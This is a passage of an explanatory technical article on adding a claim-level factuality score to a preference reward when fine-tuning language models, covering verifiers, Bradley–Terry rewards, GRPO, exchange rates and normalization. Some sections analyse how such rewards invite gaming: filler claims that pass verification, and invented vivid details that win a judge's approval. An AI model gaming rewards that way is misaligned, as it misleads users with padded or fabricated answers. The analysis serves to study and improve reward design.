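# Adding a factuality score to a preference reward when fine-tuning language models

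## The factuality score, the preference reward and how they are added

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, then fine-tune it by adjusting its parameters further so that it gives better answers. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a set of prompts, a program gives each answer a number called a reward, and an algorithm changes the parameters to make high-reward answers more probable. Researchers call the model in this setting a *policy*, a mapping from prompts to probabilities over answers.

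For answers of a paragraph or more, developers can use two different rewards. A *factuality score* comes from splitting an answer into claims and checking each one against evidence. A *preference reward* is a single number for the answer's overall quality, either from a model trained on human comparisons or from a language model acting as judge. Many developers want both accuracy and quality, so they multiply each number by a weight and train on the sum, a method called *linear scalarization*.

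### From an answer to a factuality score

The pipeline that produces the factuality score is the *verifier*. A short example shows its stages. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, print a long answer that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, gave when asked what the Bellevue Hospital Center is. Condensed, and with an opinion added at the end, it runs:

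> Bellevue Hospital Center is a public hospital in New York City. Few American hospitals have operated for longer without a break. John Watts founded it in 1738. Its emergency department is among the busiest in the city and handles over 170,000 visits a year. No hospital has a more romantic past.

The verifier VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) first extracts claims from the answer. A language model reads each sentence along with the question, up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence, so the model can replace "it" with the hospital's name. The model keeps claims that describe a single event or state and that an outside source could confirm, and it skips opinions, advice and fiction. It therefore drops the remark about a romantic past, leaving five claims.

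| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Bellevue Hospital Center is a public hospital in New York City. | supported |
| Few American hospitals have operated continuously for longer than Bellevue. | supported |
| John Watts founded Bellevue in 1738. | unsupported |
| Bellevue's emergency department is among the busiest in New York City. | supported |
| Bellevue's emergency department handles over 170,000 visits a year. | unsupported |

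The pipeline then sends each claim to Google Search and collects up to ten results, each with its title, snippet and link. A language model reads the claim beside those results and labels it as supported only if they support every part of it and contradict none. A claim that names the right founder but the wrong year would therefore fail. Chen and colleagues list the founder, the year and the number of visits among the base model's fabrications, and a verifier that worked as intended would return the labels in the table.

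VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" if the search results either contradict it or are inconclusive, so an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. When Song and colleagues had annotators label 320 claims by hand, the search results supported 176, contradicted only 9 and were inconclusive for the other 135. One of the inconclusive claims was that Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab intended to create positive behaviour change. A search result mentioned the lab, but none mentioned that purpose.

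The score itself is arithmetic on two counts. Let $T$ be the number of checkable claims in an answer and $S$ the number that the evidence supports. *Precision* is

$$P = \frac{S}{T},$$

which for the Bellevue answer is 3/5, or 0.6. $S$ on its own is the *detail level*. Precision takes no account of how much an answer covers: one correct sentence and fifty correct sentences both score 1. *Recall at K* brings quantity in by fixing a budget $K$, the number of supported claims at which an answer counts as complete, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two:

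$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K},$$

with F1@K set to 0 when $S = 0$. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so an answer needs both to score well.

The F1 score depends heavily on $K$. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims that the tested models produced in each domain, which was 4 for a set of questions with short answers and 32 for LongFact, the set of long-answer prompts that includes the Bellevue question. With $K=4$, the Bellevue answer has a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.67. Its F1 falls to 0.16 with $K=32$ and to 0.06 with $K=100$, the value used in *FactAlign* (2024). *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets $K$ to the median number of supported claims. The choice of $K$ can also change how models rank. According to *HalluLens* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in the original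 LongFact tests, 92.8 percent, but its F1@64 was only 73.5, against 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo's own score dropped to 66.4 when $K$ rose to 178. Chen and colleagues consider $K$ "semi-arbitrary" and report $S$ instead, which seems more informative because readers can see precision and $S$ separately.

VeriScore had two predecessors, FActScore and SAFE. FActScore (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits biographies into "atomic facts" that each contain one piece of information, checks them against Wikipedia and reports only precision. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) rewrites vague claims, discards those it classifies as irrelevant, checks the rest with Google Search, and adds recall through F1@K. VeriScore also uses search and F1@K, but it extracts only verifiable claims and resolves references during extraction, so it doesn't need SAFE's rewriting and relevance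 steps.

These differences change the precision. If an extractor split the sentence about John Watts into a claim about the founder and a claim about the year, it would find six claims in the Bellevue answer, and precision would be 0.5.

### From comparisons to a preference reward

A preference reward starts from people's choices between answers. For *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) sampled four answers to each question and asked workers to compare all six pairs, with ties allowed. A *reward model*, usually a language model that outputs a single number, then learns to reproduce people's choices.

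The link between number and choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ as

$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 percent chance of winning the comparison. A reward lead of 1 raises that chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under this formula.

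The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves each predicted choice unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. The unit is also a convention. Chess ratings use the same model with a different constant, which turns a lead of 1 on the scale above into a lead of about 174 points without changing the predictions. Even with the constant fixed, the spread of the rewards depends on the data and the training. If annotators always prefer one answer to another, the fit keeps improving as the lead grows, so the final lead depends on when the reward model's developers stopped training. A reward of 3.2 therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. For precision, by contrast, 0 and 1 have fixed meanings.

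Some developers ask a language model to judge answers instead of using a reward model. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, the base model (the model before this training) writes its own answer to the question, compares it with the new answer and decides which is better. The reward is 1 if the new answer wins and 0 if it does not. Averaged over many prompts, it is a win rate against the base model. The reward has a fixed range, but it doesn't distinguish a narrow win from a large one.

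### What each signal misses

Reward models tend to favour long answers in an attractive style, and they can overlook factual errors in them. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, measured this on RM-Bench, where a reward model must pick the better of two responses. On the hard chat questions, ArmoRM, a well-regarded reward model, picked correctly 34.6 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent. Adding checks for factuality and instruction-following raised this to 60.2 percent. Removing only the factuality check cut accuracy on the normal and hard questions together from 73.1 to 54.0 percent. RM-Bench contains pairs that differ in factual correctness, so it was bound to expose this weakness, and the results don't show how often the weakness decides comparisons in ordinary use. Human comparisons have a related problem, as Wu and colleagues found that their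 workers agreed less when they compared whole answers than when they marked particular kinds of error.

The factuality score can also reward a long response that is accurate but omits important information or strays from the question. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that gets its facts largely right but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Chen and colleagues found a worse case in early experiments. Asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. These facts are *filler claims*, which the evidence supports but which do not address the question. VeriScore counts them like any other claim, and Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*,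 make the same criticism of FActScore and SAFE. Recall does not solve this problem, because it removes the advantage of a very short answer but rewards filler up to the budget $K$.

A person who wanted to know about Leon Wildes would reject that reply at once, and a verifier would catch the invented founder of Bellevue that a reward model might miss. This is the reason for using both a preference reward and a factuality score.

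Combining rewards in a weighted sum is older than language models. It is the simplest technique in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies agents with several rewards, such as a robot that should move fast and also save its battery. In 2023 Wu and colleagues applied it to language models, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They trained the factuality model on errors that people had marked. Developers who used automatic verifiers mostly worked offline at first. They scored a fixed collection of answers, arranged them in better-and-worse pairs, and trained on the pairs. Peng and colleagues built such pairs from a sum of preference and correctness scores.

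Speed was one obstacle to online training, which needs a score for every answer the model writes while it learns. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer. From 2025, several groups nevertheless used factuality checks during online training, some of them on short questions with known answers. For long answers, Chen and colleagues ran the extraction, search and labelling steps in parallel, which cut the scoring time to under five seconds. Their reward was the sum of precision, a term for detail and the judge's verdict. They describe the result as the first online recipe for long-form factuality.

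### The weighted sum and the training update

Write $f(x,y)$ for the factuality score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $p(x,y)$ for its preference reward, and $w_f$ and $w_p$ for the two reward weights. Training looks for the policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, that makes the following as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,w_f\, f(x,y) + w_p\, p(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

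The first part is the weighted sum, averaged over the policy's answers. The second is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The starting model is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers. It is zero at the start of training. If the policy later writes answers that are ten times as probable under it as under the starting model, the penalty is about $2.3\beta$. Wu and colleagues include the penalty to keep the text fluent, and it also limits how far the policy can drift towards odd answers that happen to score well. Multiplying $w_f$, $w_p$ and $\beta$ by the same positive number does not change the best policy, so only their ratios matter.

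An algorithm uses these scores to update the model's parameters. Wu and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) replaces that network with the average reward over a group of answers.

1. The policy writes several answers to one prompt. Chen and colleagues use four.
2. The verifier and the reward model or judge score each answer, and the program forms the weighted sum.
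3. The program subtracts the group's average from each sum. The difference is the answer's *advantage*.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative, in proportion to its size. A limit on how far any token's probability can usefully move in one update keeps the steps small.
5. The updated policy writes a new group of answers to the next prompt.

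Suppose that four answers about Bellevue receive the scores below, with a weight of 1 on precision and 0.1 on a judge's verdict.

| Answer | Precision | Judge's verdict | Weighted sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | +0.15 |
| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| D | 0.80 | 1 | 0.90 | +0.15 |

Answer A beat the reference answer but still becomes slightly less probable, because its total is below the group's average of 0.75. B lost to the reference answer and gets the same adjustment as D, because the algorithm uses only the total and treats answers with equal totals alike. When all four totals are equal, the scores produce no update.

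Subtracting the average also removes the effect of the arbitrary zero point in Bradley–Terry rewards, because a constant added to the reward of every answer to a prompt raises the average by the same amount and cancels. The arbitrary unit still matters, because a preference reward on a scale ten times as wide would contribute ten times as much to every advantage at the same weight.

The total also doesn't show whether one trained model *Pareto-dominates* another, meaning that it is at least as good on both factuality and preference and better on at least one. If each model is better on one score, neither dominates, and the weights determine which has the higher total.

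## What the sum asks of a model: the exchange rate between truth and preference

The objective $J$ has an exact solution, which shows what the weighted sum rewards whatever algorithm a developer uses. Take a single prompt $x$ and suppose that the policy could assign any probabilities at all to the possible answers. The policy that maximizes $J$ is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w_f\, f(x,y) + w_p\, p(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

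where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's weighted sum, and rescale.

The proof is short. Write $R$ for the weighted sum. Substituting the definition of $\pi^*$ into the objective for one prompt gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

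The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z(x)$ and leaves the odds between them:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w_f}{\beta}\,\Delta f + \frac{w_p}{\beta}\,\Delta p\right),$$

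where $\Delta f$ and $\Delta p$ are the leads of $y_1$ over $y_2$ on the two scores. Only $w_f/\beta$ and $w_p/\beta$ appear. With $w_f = 1$, $w_p = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, they are 20 and 2. An extra 0.1 of precision then multiplies the odds by $e^2$, about 7.4, and so does winning the judge's comparison. Halving $\beta$ squares both factors, to about 55.

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditioned Language Policy*, give the reward a weight of $1-\alpha$ and the divergence a weight of $\alpha$, which is equivalent to setting $\beta = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. They fine-tune summarization models on pairs of rewards such as factuality and quality. They use the fact that, when the two reward weights add up to 1, the best policy's logits (its log-probabilities before rescaling) are the weighted average of the logits of two specialists, each optimal for one reward alone. After rescaling,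 an answer that both specialists avoid can still be the most likely under the sum. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a prompt has three possible answers. The first scores 1 and 0 on the two rewards, the second 0 and 1, and the third 0.75 on both. If the starting model finds all three equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.05, each specialist writes the third answer less than 1 percent of the time, while the best policy for equal weights writes it about 99 percent of the time.

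Real training stops short of this optimum because one set of parameters has to serve every prompt, the run is finite, and the algorithm learns only from answers the policy generates. The formula gives the direction in which training pushes the policy.

### One rate for every question

Suppose that the starting model finds two answers equally likely. Under $\pi^*$ they stay equally likely exactly when $w_f\,\Delta f = -\,w_p\,\Delta p$. One unit of preference reward therefore makes up for a loss of

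$$\text{exchange rate} = \frac{w_p}{w_f}$$

in the factuality score. The KL strength $\beta$ has dropped out. It controls how strongly the policy responds to a difference in totals, and has no influence on which answer has the higher total. With weights of 1 and 0.1, a win is worth 0.1 of precision at any $\beta$.

Economists call a similar quantity the marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one good a person would give up for a little more of another. For most goods, the rate changes with how much the person already has. Someone with ten loaves and no water will give up more bread for a glass of water than someone with one loaf. In a weighted sum, the rate is fixed. A drop in precision from 1.0 to 0.9 lowers the reward as much as a drop from 0.3 to 0.2, whether the answer is about a medicine or a film. A developer could vary the weights by topic, but would need a reliable way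 to sort prompts by topic and a separate rate for each.

### The rate in a working reward

The reward that Chen and colleagues used for online training is

$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the judge prefers the answer to the reference}].$$

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no checkable claims. The second rewards detail, with each further supported claim adding less than the one before. The last adds $\mu$ for a win. Answers must give a passage of reasoning followed by a final answer, and any that break this format receive −1 instead. With the weights tested, every well-formed answer scores at least 0, so breaking the format is the only fault that an answer's other merits cannot offset.

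The main model uses $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$. With these weights, winning the comparison offsets three extra unsupported claims in an answer with 29 checkable claims. An answer with 27 supported claims that loses gets a reward of 27/30, or 0.9. An answer with 24 supported claims that wins gets 24/30 + 0.1, which is also 0.9.

A win always offsets the same loss of precision, but the number of claims this represents grows with $T$. With $T$ held fixed, turning one supported claim into an unsupported one lowers precision by $1/(T+1)$, so a win offsets $\mu(T+1)$ such changes.

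| Checkable claims in the answer | Cost of one unsupported claim | Unsupported claims that a win offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.100 | 1 |
| 29 | 0.033 | 3 |
| 59 | 0.017 | 6 |
| 99 | 0.010 | 10 |

Across Chen and colleagues' six benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 23.5 supported and 22.1 unsupported claims per answer. At that length, a win offsets almost five errors. It is hard to see why a longer answer should be allowed more errors, since a reader who acts on one sentence gets no benefit from the length of the rest.

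### When one more claim raises the reward

A model that is writing an answer has to settle, in effect, whether to include a claim that may be wrong. Suppose the answer so far has $S$ supported claims out of $T$, and the verifier would support the next one with probability $q$. If the claim leaves the judge's verdict unchanged, adding it changes the expected reward by

$$\frac{S+q}{T+2} - \frac{S}{T+1} + q\,\lambda \log\frac{S+2}{S+1} \;=\; \frac{q(T+1) - S}{(T+1)(T+2)} + q\,\lambda \log\frac{S+2}{S+1}.$$

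At $\lambda = 0$ this is positive when

$$q > \frac{S}{T+1}.$$

So a claim raises the reward if it is more likely to pass than the answer's current (smoothed) precision. With a detail term the threshold is lower:

$$q > \frac{S}{T+1}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + \lambda\,(T+2)\log\frac{S+2}{S+1}}.$$

For 20 supported claims out of 29, it is about 0.67 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.66 at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.58 at $\lambda = 0.1$. The state of the answer matters more than $\lambda$ does over this range:

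| Answer so far | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 claims supported | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 20 of 29 claims supported | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 29 of 29 claims supported | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The threshold for adding a claim is lowest on the subjects the model knows least about. If a user asks about an obscure person and three of the model's nine claims so far are right, adding a guess with a one-in-three chance of being true still raises the expected reward. On a familiar subject, where every claim so far is right, the same reward discourages adding a claim that is 95 percent certain. Few readers would want a laxer standard for the obscure person. A reward that added 1 for each supported claim and subtracted 9 for each unsupported one would set the threshold at 90 percent certainty in both cases.

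The 1 in the denominator also has the side effect that, at a fixed precision, the reward rises with the number of claims, even at $\lambda = 0$. This is clear when the first term is written as $PT/(1+T)$, as Amatya and colleagues do. At a precision of 0.9, the term is 0.82 for ten claims and 0.89 for a hundred, a difference equal to almost three quarters of the reward for a win.

Now let the claim affect the judge as well. If it raises the probability of winning by $\delta$, the expected reward gains a further $\mu\delta$. For the answer with 20 of 29 claims supported, at $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the condition becomes

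$$q > 0.67 - 3.1\,\delta.$$

A claim that makes the answer 10 percentage points more likely to win needs only a 36 percent chance of being supported to raise the reward. A claim that makes a win 22 points more likely raises the reward even if it is certain to fail verification. A vivid invented detail could do that if the judge cannot tell that it is invented.

The incentive to add filler claims follows from the same inequality. A claim that is certain to pass adds 0.011 to the reward here, so it is worth including unless it lowers the probability of winning by more than about 11 points. One irrelevant but true sentence will seldom lower it that much. Leaving filler out is better only if the judge penalizes it quite sharply, and whether judges did so in training is a question for the experiments.

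### When adding is justified

Decision theorists have worked out when a sum can represent someone's preferences. For example, a person might be choosing between cars that differ in price, comfort and safety. Price and comfort are *preferentially independent* of safety if the person ranks combinations of price and comfort the same way however safe the car is. The attributes are mutually preferentially independent when every subset of them is independent of the rest. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* describes this assumption as one of the most widely used in building multiattribute utility functions, and states it as a condition on trade-offs, requiring that how much of one attribute a person would exchange for another not depend on the levels of the remaining ones.

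In *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, Debreu (1959) proved that if at least three attributes matter, mutual preferential independence holds, and the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, then a sum $v_1(a_1) + \dots + v_n(a_n)$ reproduces the ranking, where each $v_i$ depends on only one attribute. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made the independence condition familiar to practitioners in their 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives.

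With only two attributes, such as a factuality score and a preference reward, independence isn't enough to prove that preferences are additive. As *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* explains, the proof also needs the Thomsen condition, which says roughly that trades must add up. Suppose a reader considers an adequately written answer with 90 percent precision as good as a polished one with 80 percent, and a clumsy answer with 80 percent as good as an adequate one with 70 percent. The condition then requires the reader to consider a clumsy answer with 90 percent as good as a polished one with 70 percent. A reader who accepts the first two comparisons but rejects the third doesn't have additive preferences.

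Even where the conditions hold, they allow the functions $v_i$ to be curved, as $\log(1+S)$ is. Linear scalarization uses a weighted sum of the raw scores, so it also requires every $v_i$ to be a straight line, which is the same as assuming a constant exchange rate.

A second gap is that the theorem concerns the ranking of answers, while $J$ is an average over answers that the policy writes at random. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, notes that a function that ranks outcomes is enough when each choice has one certain outcome, but not when outcomes are uncertain. If we ignore the KL penalty, a policy that always writes answers with a precision of 0.8 has the same average as one that alternates between 1.0 and 0.6. A person who depends on the answers may well prefer the first policy, even if they rank any two single answers exactly as the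 sum does. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) finds a related omission in decision analysis, where some papers justify an additive function by preferential independence without mentioning the assumptions about strength of preference that go with it.

### A wrong dose in a well-liked answer

A medical question is a good test of independence. Suppose a user asks how to take a medicine. The dose in the answer is either correct or ten times too high, and the writing is either clear, warm and confident or awkward enough to put the reader off, which gives four possible answers.

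Good writing improves the answer when the dose is correct but probably makes it worse when the dose is wrong, because the reader is more likely to believe a well-written answer and take the medicine. An awkward answer might lead the reader to check the leaflet in the box.

No additive function can represent that ranking. If $v$ scores the dose and $u$ the writing, the first comparison requires $u(\text{good}) > u(\text{awkward})$ and the second requires the opposite. Changing the weights or the shapes of $u$ and $v$ doesn't remove the contradiction. It remains even if we assume only that good writing is worth nothing once the dose is wrong, because the second comparison then requires the two values of $u$ to be equal.

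*Beyond Truth Discovery* (2026), a paper on misinformation during hurricanes and wildfires, grades the severity of a false claim by combining how believable it is with how harmful it would be to someone who believed it. A dangerous claim that nobody would believe is therefore less severe than one that is both dangerous and convincing, and so is a convincing claim about something trivial. The framework was not built for chatbot answers, and it doesn't measure whether readers like the text around a claim. But if pleasant, confident writing makes a claim more believable, the preference reward rises with one of the two components of severity.

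When independence fails, decision analysts usually redefine the attributes. A developer could replace precision with an estimate of expected harm, weighting each false claim by how dangerous and how believable it is in context. A sum of that score and the preference reward might be defensible, but it would require a verifier that assesses the whole answer from the user's point of view, which today's claim-by-claim pipelines don't attempt. The plain sum is a better approximation for low-stakes questions, since an error about a film is rarely harmful enough for good writing to make the answer worse.

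### Claims of unequal importance

The wrong dose also shows a simpler problem with the factuality score, which is that it counts every error equally. In an answer with 29 checkable claims, getting the dose wrong lowers the score by 1/30 of a point, the same as getting the year of the drug's approval wrong. Gaining a third of a preference win is enough to offset either error.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how little the most important fact counts. They had GPT-4o write paragraph-length answers to 6,733 queries from six datasets, some open-ended ("tell me a bio of" someone) and some with a single correct answer. The model then wrote two altered versions of each answer, one that falsified the most important fact and one that omitted it. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the falsified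 version opens by describing him as a medicine man of the Sioux but keeps nearly everything else, including a later mention of the Chiricahua Apache.

| Average score, percent | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, open-ended queries | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| FActScore, single-answer queries | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Precision on vital claims only, open-ended | 82.7 | 82.9 | 75.4 |
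| Precision on vital claims only, single-answer | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |

Falsifying the answer to the user's question lowered precision by five or six points. Leaving the answer out did not lower precision, and on single-answer queries the average rose slightly. If the reward of Chen and colleagues reflected the falsehood to the same extent, the loss on open-ended queries would equal about half a win.

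The lower rows of the table show a possible remedy. Wanner and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label each claim as vital, okay or less important for the query, then computed precision on the vital claims alone. The drop grew to 24 points for single-answer queries. It stayed at about seven for open-ended ones, because a biography has no single most important fact and GPT-4o labelled 11 of 29 claims as vital. They also tried a stricter test that flags an answer if any vital claim is unsupported. On single-answer queries, it flagged 90 percent of the falsified answers but also 45 percent of the originals.

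A developer could instead give every claim a severity weight $s_i$ and compute precision as the supported claims' share of the total weight. If the dose counts 20 and the other 28 claims count 1 each, a wrong dose lowers precision by 20/48, or 0.42, which is more than four wins are worth at $\mu = 0.1$. Choosing the weights is difficult. Wanner and colleagues leave open how to set them, but suggest that they would have to match what users care about and might depend on the type of query.

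Existing proposals weight facts by how often they are mentioned or how important they are to the question, not by how much harm an error could do. *MAD-Fact* (2025) collects reference answers from several strong models, merges their claims and gives more weight to facts that more of the answers mention. A rare but fatal drug interaction that one model in five mentions would get a low weight. *Beyond Precision* (2026) applies importance weights to recall, so omitting a core fact lowers the score more than omitting a peripheral one. But its precision is still the unweighted fraction of supported claims, so a wrong dose counts the same as any other unsupported claim. Importance to the question also differs from danger. If a user asks only what a medicine is for, the dose is peripheral, but getting it wrong can do just as much harm.

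### Trades between users

$J$ averages over prompts as well as over answers. This would be harmless if the policy were unconstrained, because each prompt could then be optimized separately. But a real model has shared parameters, so an update that improves its answers to one kind of question can worsen its answers to another. Under $J$, such an update is worthwhile if it raises the average.

Suppose 980 of every 1,000 prompts are general and 20 concern medication, with a factuality weight of $w_f = 1$ and a preference weight of $w_p = 0.1$. An update that raises the win rate on the general prompts by one percentage point adds 980 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.98 to the total reward. The total stays the same if the update also lowers precision on each medication prompt by 0.98/20 = 0.049, or about one and a half claims in an answer of 30. In the total, a barely noticeable gain in style for most users offsets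 extra medical errors for a few, who receive none of the gain.

Comparing answers only within a prompt, as GRPO does, doesn't prevent this, because all the updates change the same parameters and the more common kind of prompt has more influence on them. A developer who reports only the average precision over all prompts won't see the trade-off either, since that average falls by only a tenth of a point in this example.

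### When the preference reward already contains some truth

The ratio $w_p/w_f$ is the correct rate between the two scores. It is the correct rate between truth and everything else only if the preference reward is indifferent to truth. Suppose that raising the factuality score by one unit raises the preference reward by $a$ units on average, and let $s$ stand for the part of the preference reward that has nothing to do with accuracy. Then $p = a f + s$, and the weighted sum becomes

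$$w_f f + w_p (a f + s) = (w_f + a\,w_p)\, f + w_p\, s.$$

The rate at which the sum exchanges truth for other qualities is therefore $w_p/(w_f + a\,w_p)$. If 10 more points of precision make an answer 20 points more likely to win, then $a = 2$. With $w_f = 1$ and $w_p = 0.1$, the rate falls from 0.1 to 0.083, so in an answer with 29 claims, the other qualities that produce a win offset about 2.5 unsupported claims instead of three. If the judge prefers confident invented detail and $a = -2$, the rate rises to 0.125 and the same qualities offset almost four.

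Developers seldom know $a$, and it probably varies by topic. On well-known subjects, a judge like the one Chen and colleagues use, the base model itself, can detect errors, which makes $a$ positive. On obscure subjects, the policy tends to fabricate where its starting model lacks knowledge, and the judge has the same gaps, so $a$ may be near zero or negative. The real exchange rate therefore varies by topic even though the nominal rate is fixed, and it probably shifts against truth where errors are hardest to detect. The correction is modest at these weights, but it would be larger with a heavier preference weight or a reward model whose scores range widely.

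### The reply that some rate is unavoidable

Defenders of the sum can answer much of this by pointing out that every consistent way of choosing between two goods implies an exchange rate. Suppose a developer has two trained models, one with a precision of 0.80 and a win rate of 55 percent, the other with 0.83 and 40 percent, and releases the first. The developer has given up 0.03 in precision for 0.15 in win rate, which on a linear scale values each point of win rate at no less than 0.2 points of precision, even if nobody wrote that rate down. An explicit weight at least lets other people see the rate and argue about it.

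Logically, the reply is slightly too strong. "Always take the more accurate answer, and consider quality only to break ties" is a consistent rule with no finite exchange rate. It violates the continuity that Debreu's theorem requires, and no real-valued function of two continuous scores can represent it. Hardly anyone would train on it, though. A nearly unreadable answer would beat a clear one because of a single claim in a hundred, and the verifier mislabels claims often enough that the difference might be its error.

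The reply therefore answers the objection that setting an exchange rate between truth and preference is improper in itself. But it doesn't justify using the same rate at every level of precision, for a dose and a date, or for users who gain and users who lose. A consistent rule can penalize the tenth error more than the first, or forbid some trades altogether, as thresholds and constraints do.

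## Putting the two scores on a common scale

If a developer gives both scores a weight of 1, the score that varies more among answers to the same prompt will mostly determine which answers become more probable. Precision ranges from 0 to 1, and four answers to a prompt may differ by only 0.1 or 0.2. A reward model's scores have no limits and may differ by several points across those answers.

Suppose that four answers to one prompt have these scores:

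| Answer | Factuality score | Preference reward | Raw sum | Standardized factuality | Standardized preference | Sum of standardized scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | +1.16 | −1.16 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.8 | 4 | 4.8 | +0.39 | +1.16 | +1.55 |
| C | 0.7 | 2 | 2.7 | −0.39 | −0.39 | −0.77 |
| D | 0.6 | 3 | 3.6 | −1.16 | +0.39 | −0.77 |

The raw sum ranks the answers B, D, C, A, with the most factual answer, A, last. This is the same order as the preference rewards alone, so the factuality score has no effect on the ranking. *Standardizing* a score means subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$, a measure of spread. Here $\sigma$ is 0.129 for factuality and 1.291 for preference. After standardization, A ranks second.

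### Effective weight

GRPO compares each answer's total with the group's average. Write $z_f$ and $z_p$ for an answer's standardized scores within its group. The difference from the average is then

$$w_f\,(f-\bar f) + w_p\,(p-\bar p) \;=\; (w_f\,\sigma_f)\,z_f + (w_p\,\sigma_p)\,z_p.$$

The number in front of each standardized score is that reward's *effective weight*, which is its reward weight multiplied by its spread among the answers compared. In the table, the effective weights are 0.129 for factuality and 1.291 for preference, so preference has ten times the influence. A factuality reward weight of 10 would make the two effective weights equal.

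If every answer in a group earns a preference reward of 100, the effective weight of preference in that group is zero. Giving both rewards the same range doesn't make their influence equal either. The four Bellevue answers have precisions of 0.6, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and two of them win. Precision and the judge's verdict both range from 0 to 1, but the verdict is always either 0 or 1, while these precisions fall in between. The standard deviation is therefore 0.58 for the verdict and only 0.18 for precision. With reward weights of 1 for precision and 0.1 for the verdict, precision has about three times the verdict's influence, rather than the ten times that the weights alone would imply.

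Dividing one effective weight by the other gives

$$\frac{w_p\,\sigma_p}{w_f\,\sigma_f} \;=\; \text{exchange rate}\times\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma_f}.$$

The spread of each score differs from prompt to prompt, and it changes during training as the policy's answers become more alike on that score. When the ratio of the two spreads changes, the exchange rate between the scores and their relative influence can't both stay fixed, so each normalization scheme holds one steady and lets the other change.

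### Scaling to a fixed range

Min–max scaling stretches each reward so that the worst answer in the group gets −1 and the best gets 1:

$$\tilde r = 2\,\frac{r-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}-1.$$

It needs only the scores in the group. For the scores in the table, it gives sums of 0, 1.33, −0.67 and −0.67, the same ranking as standardization.

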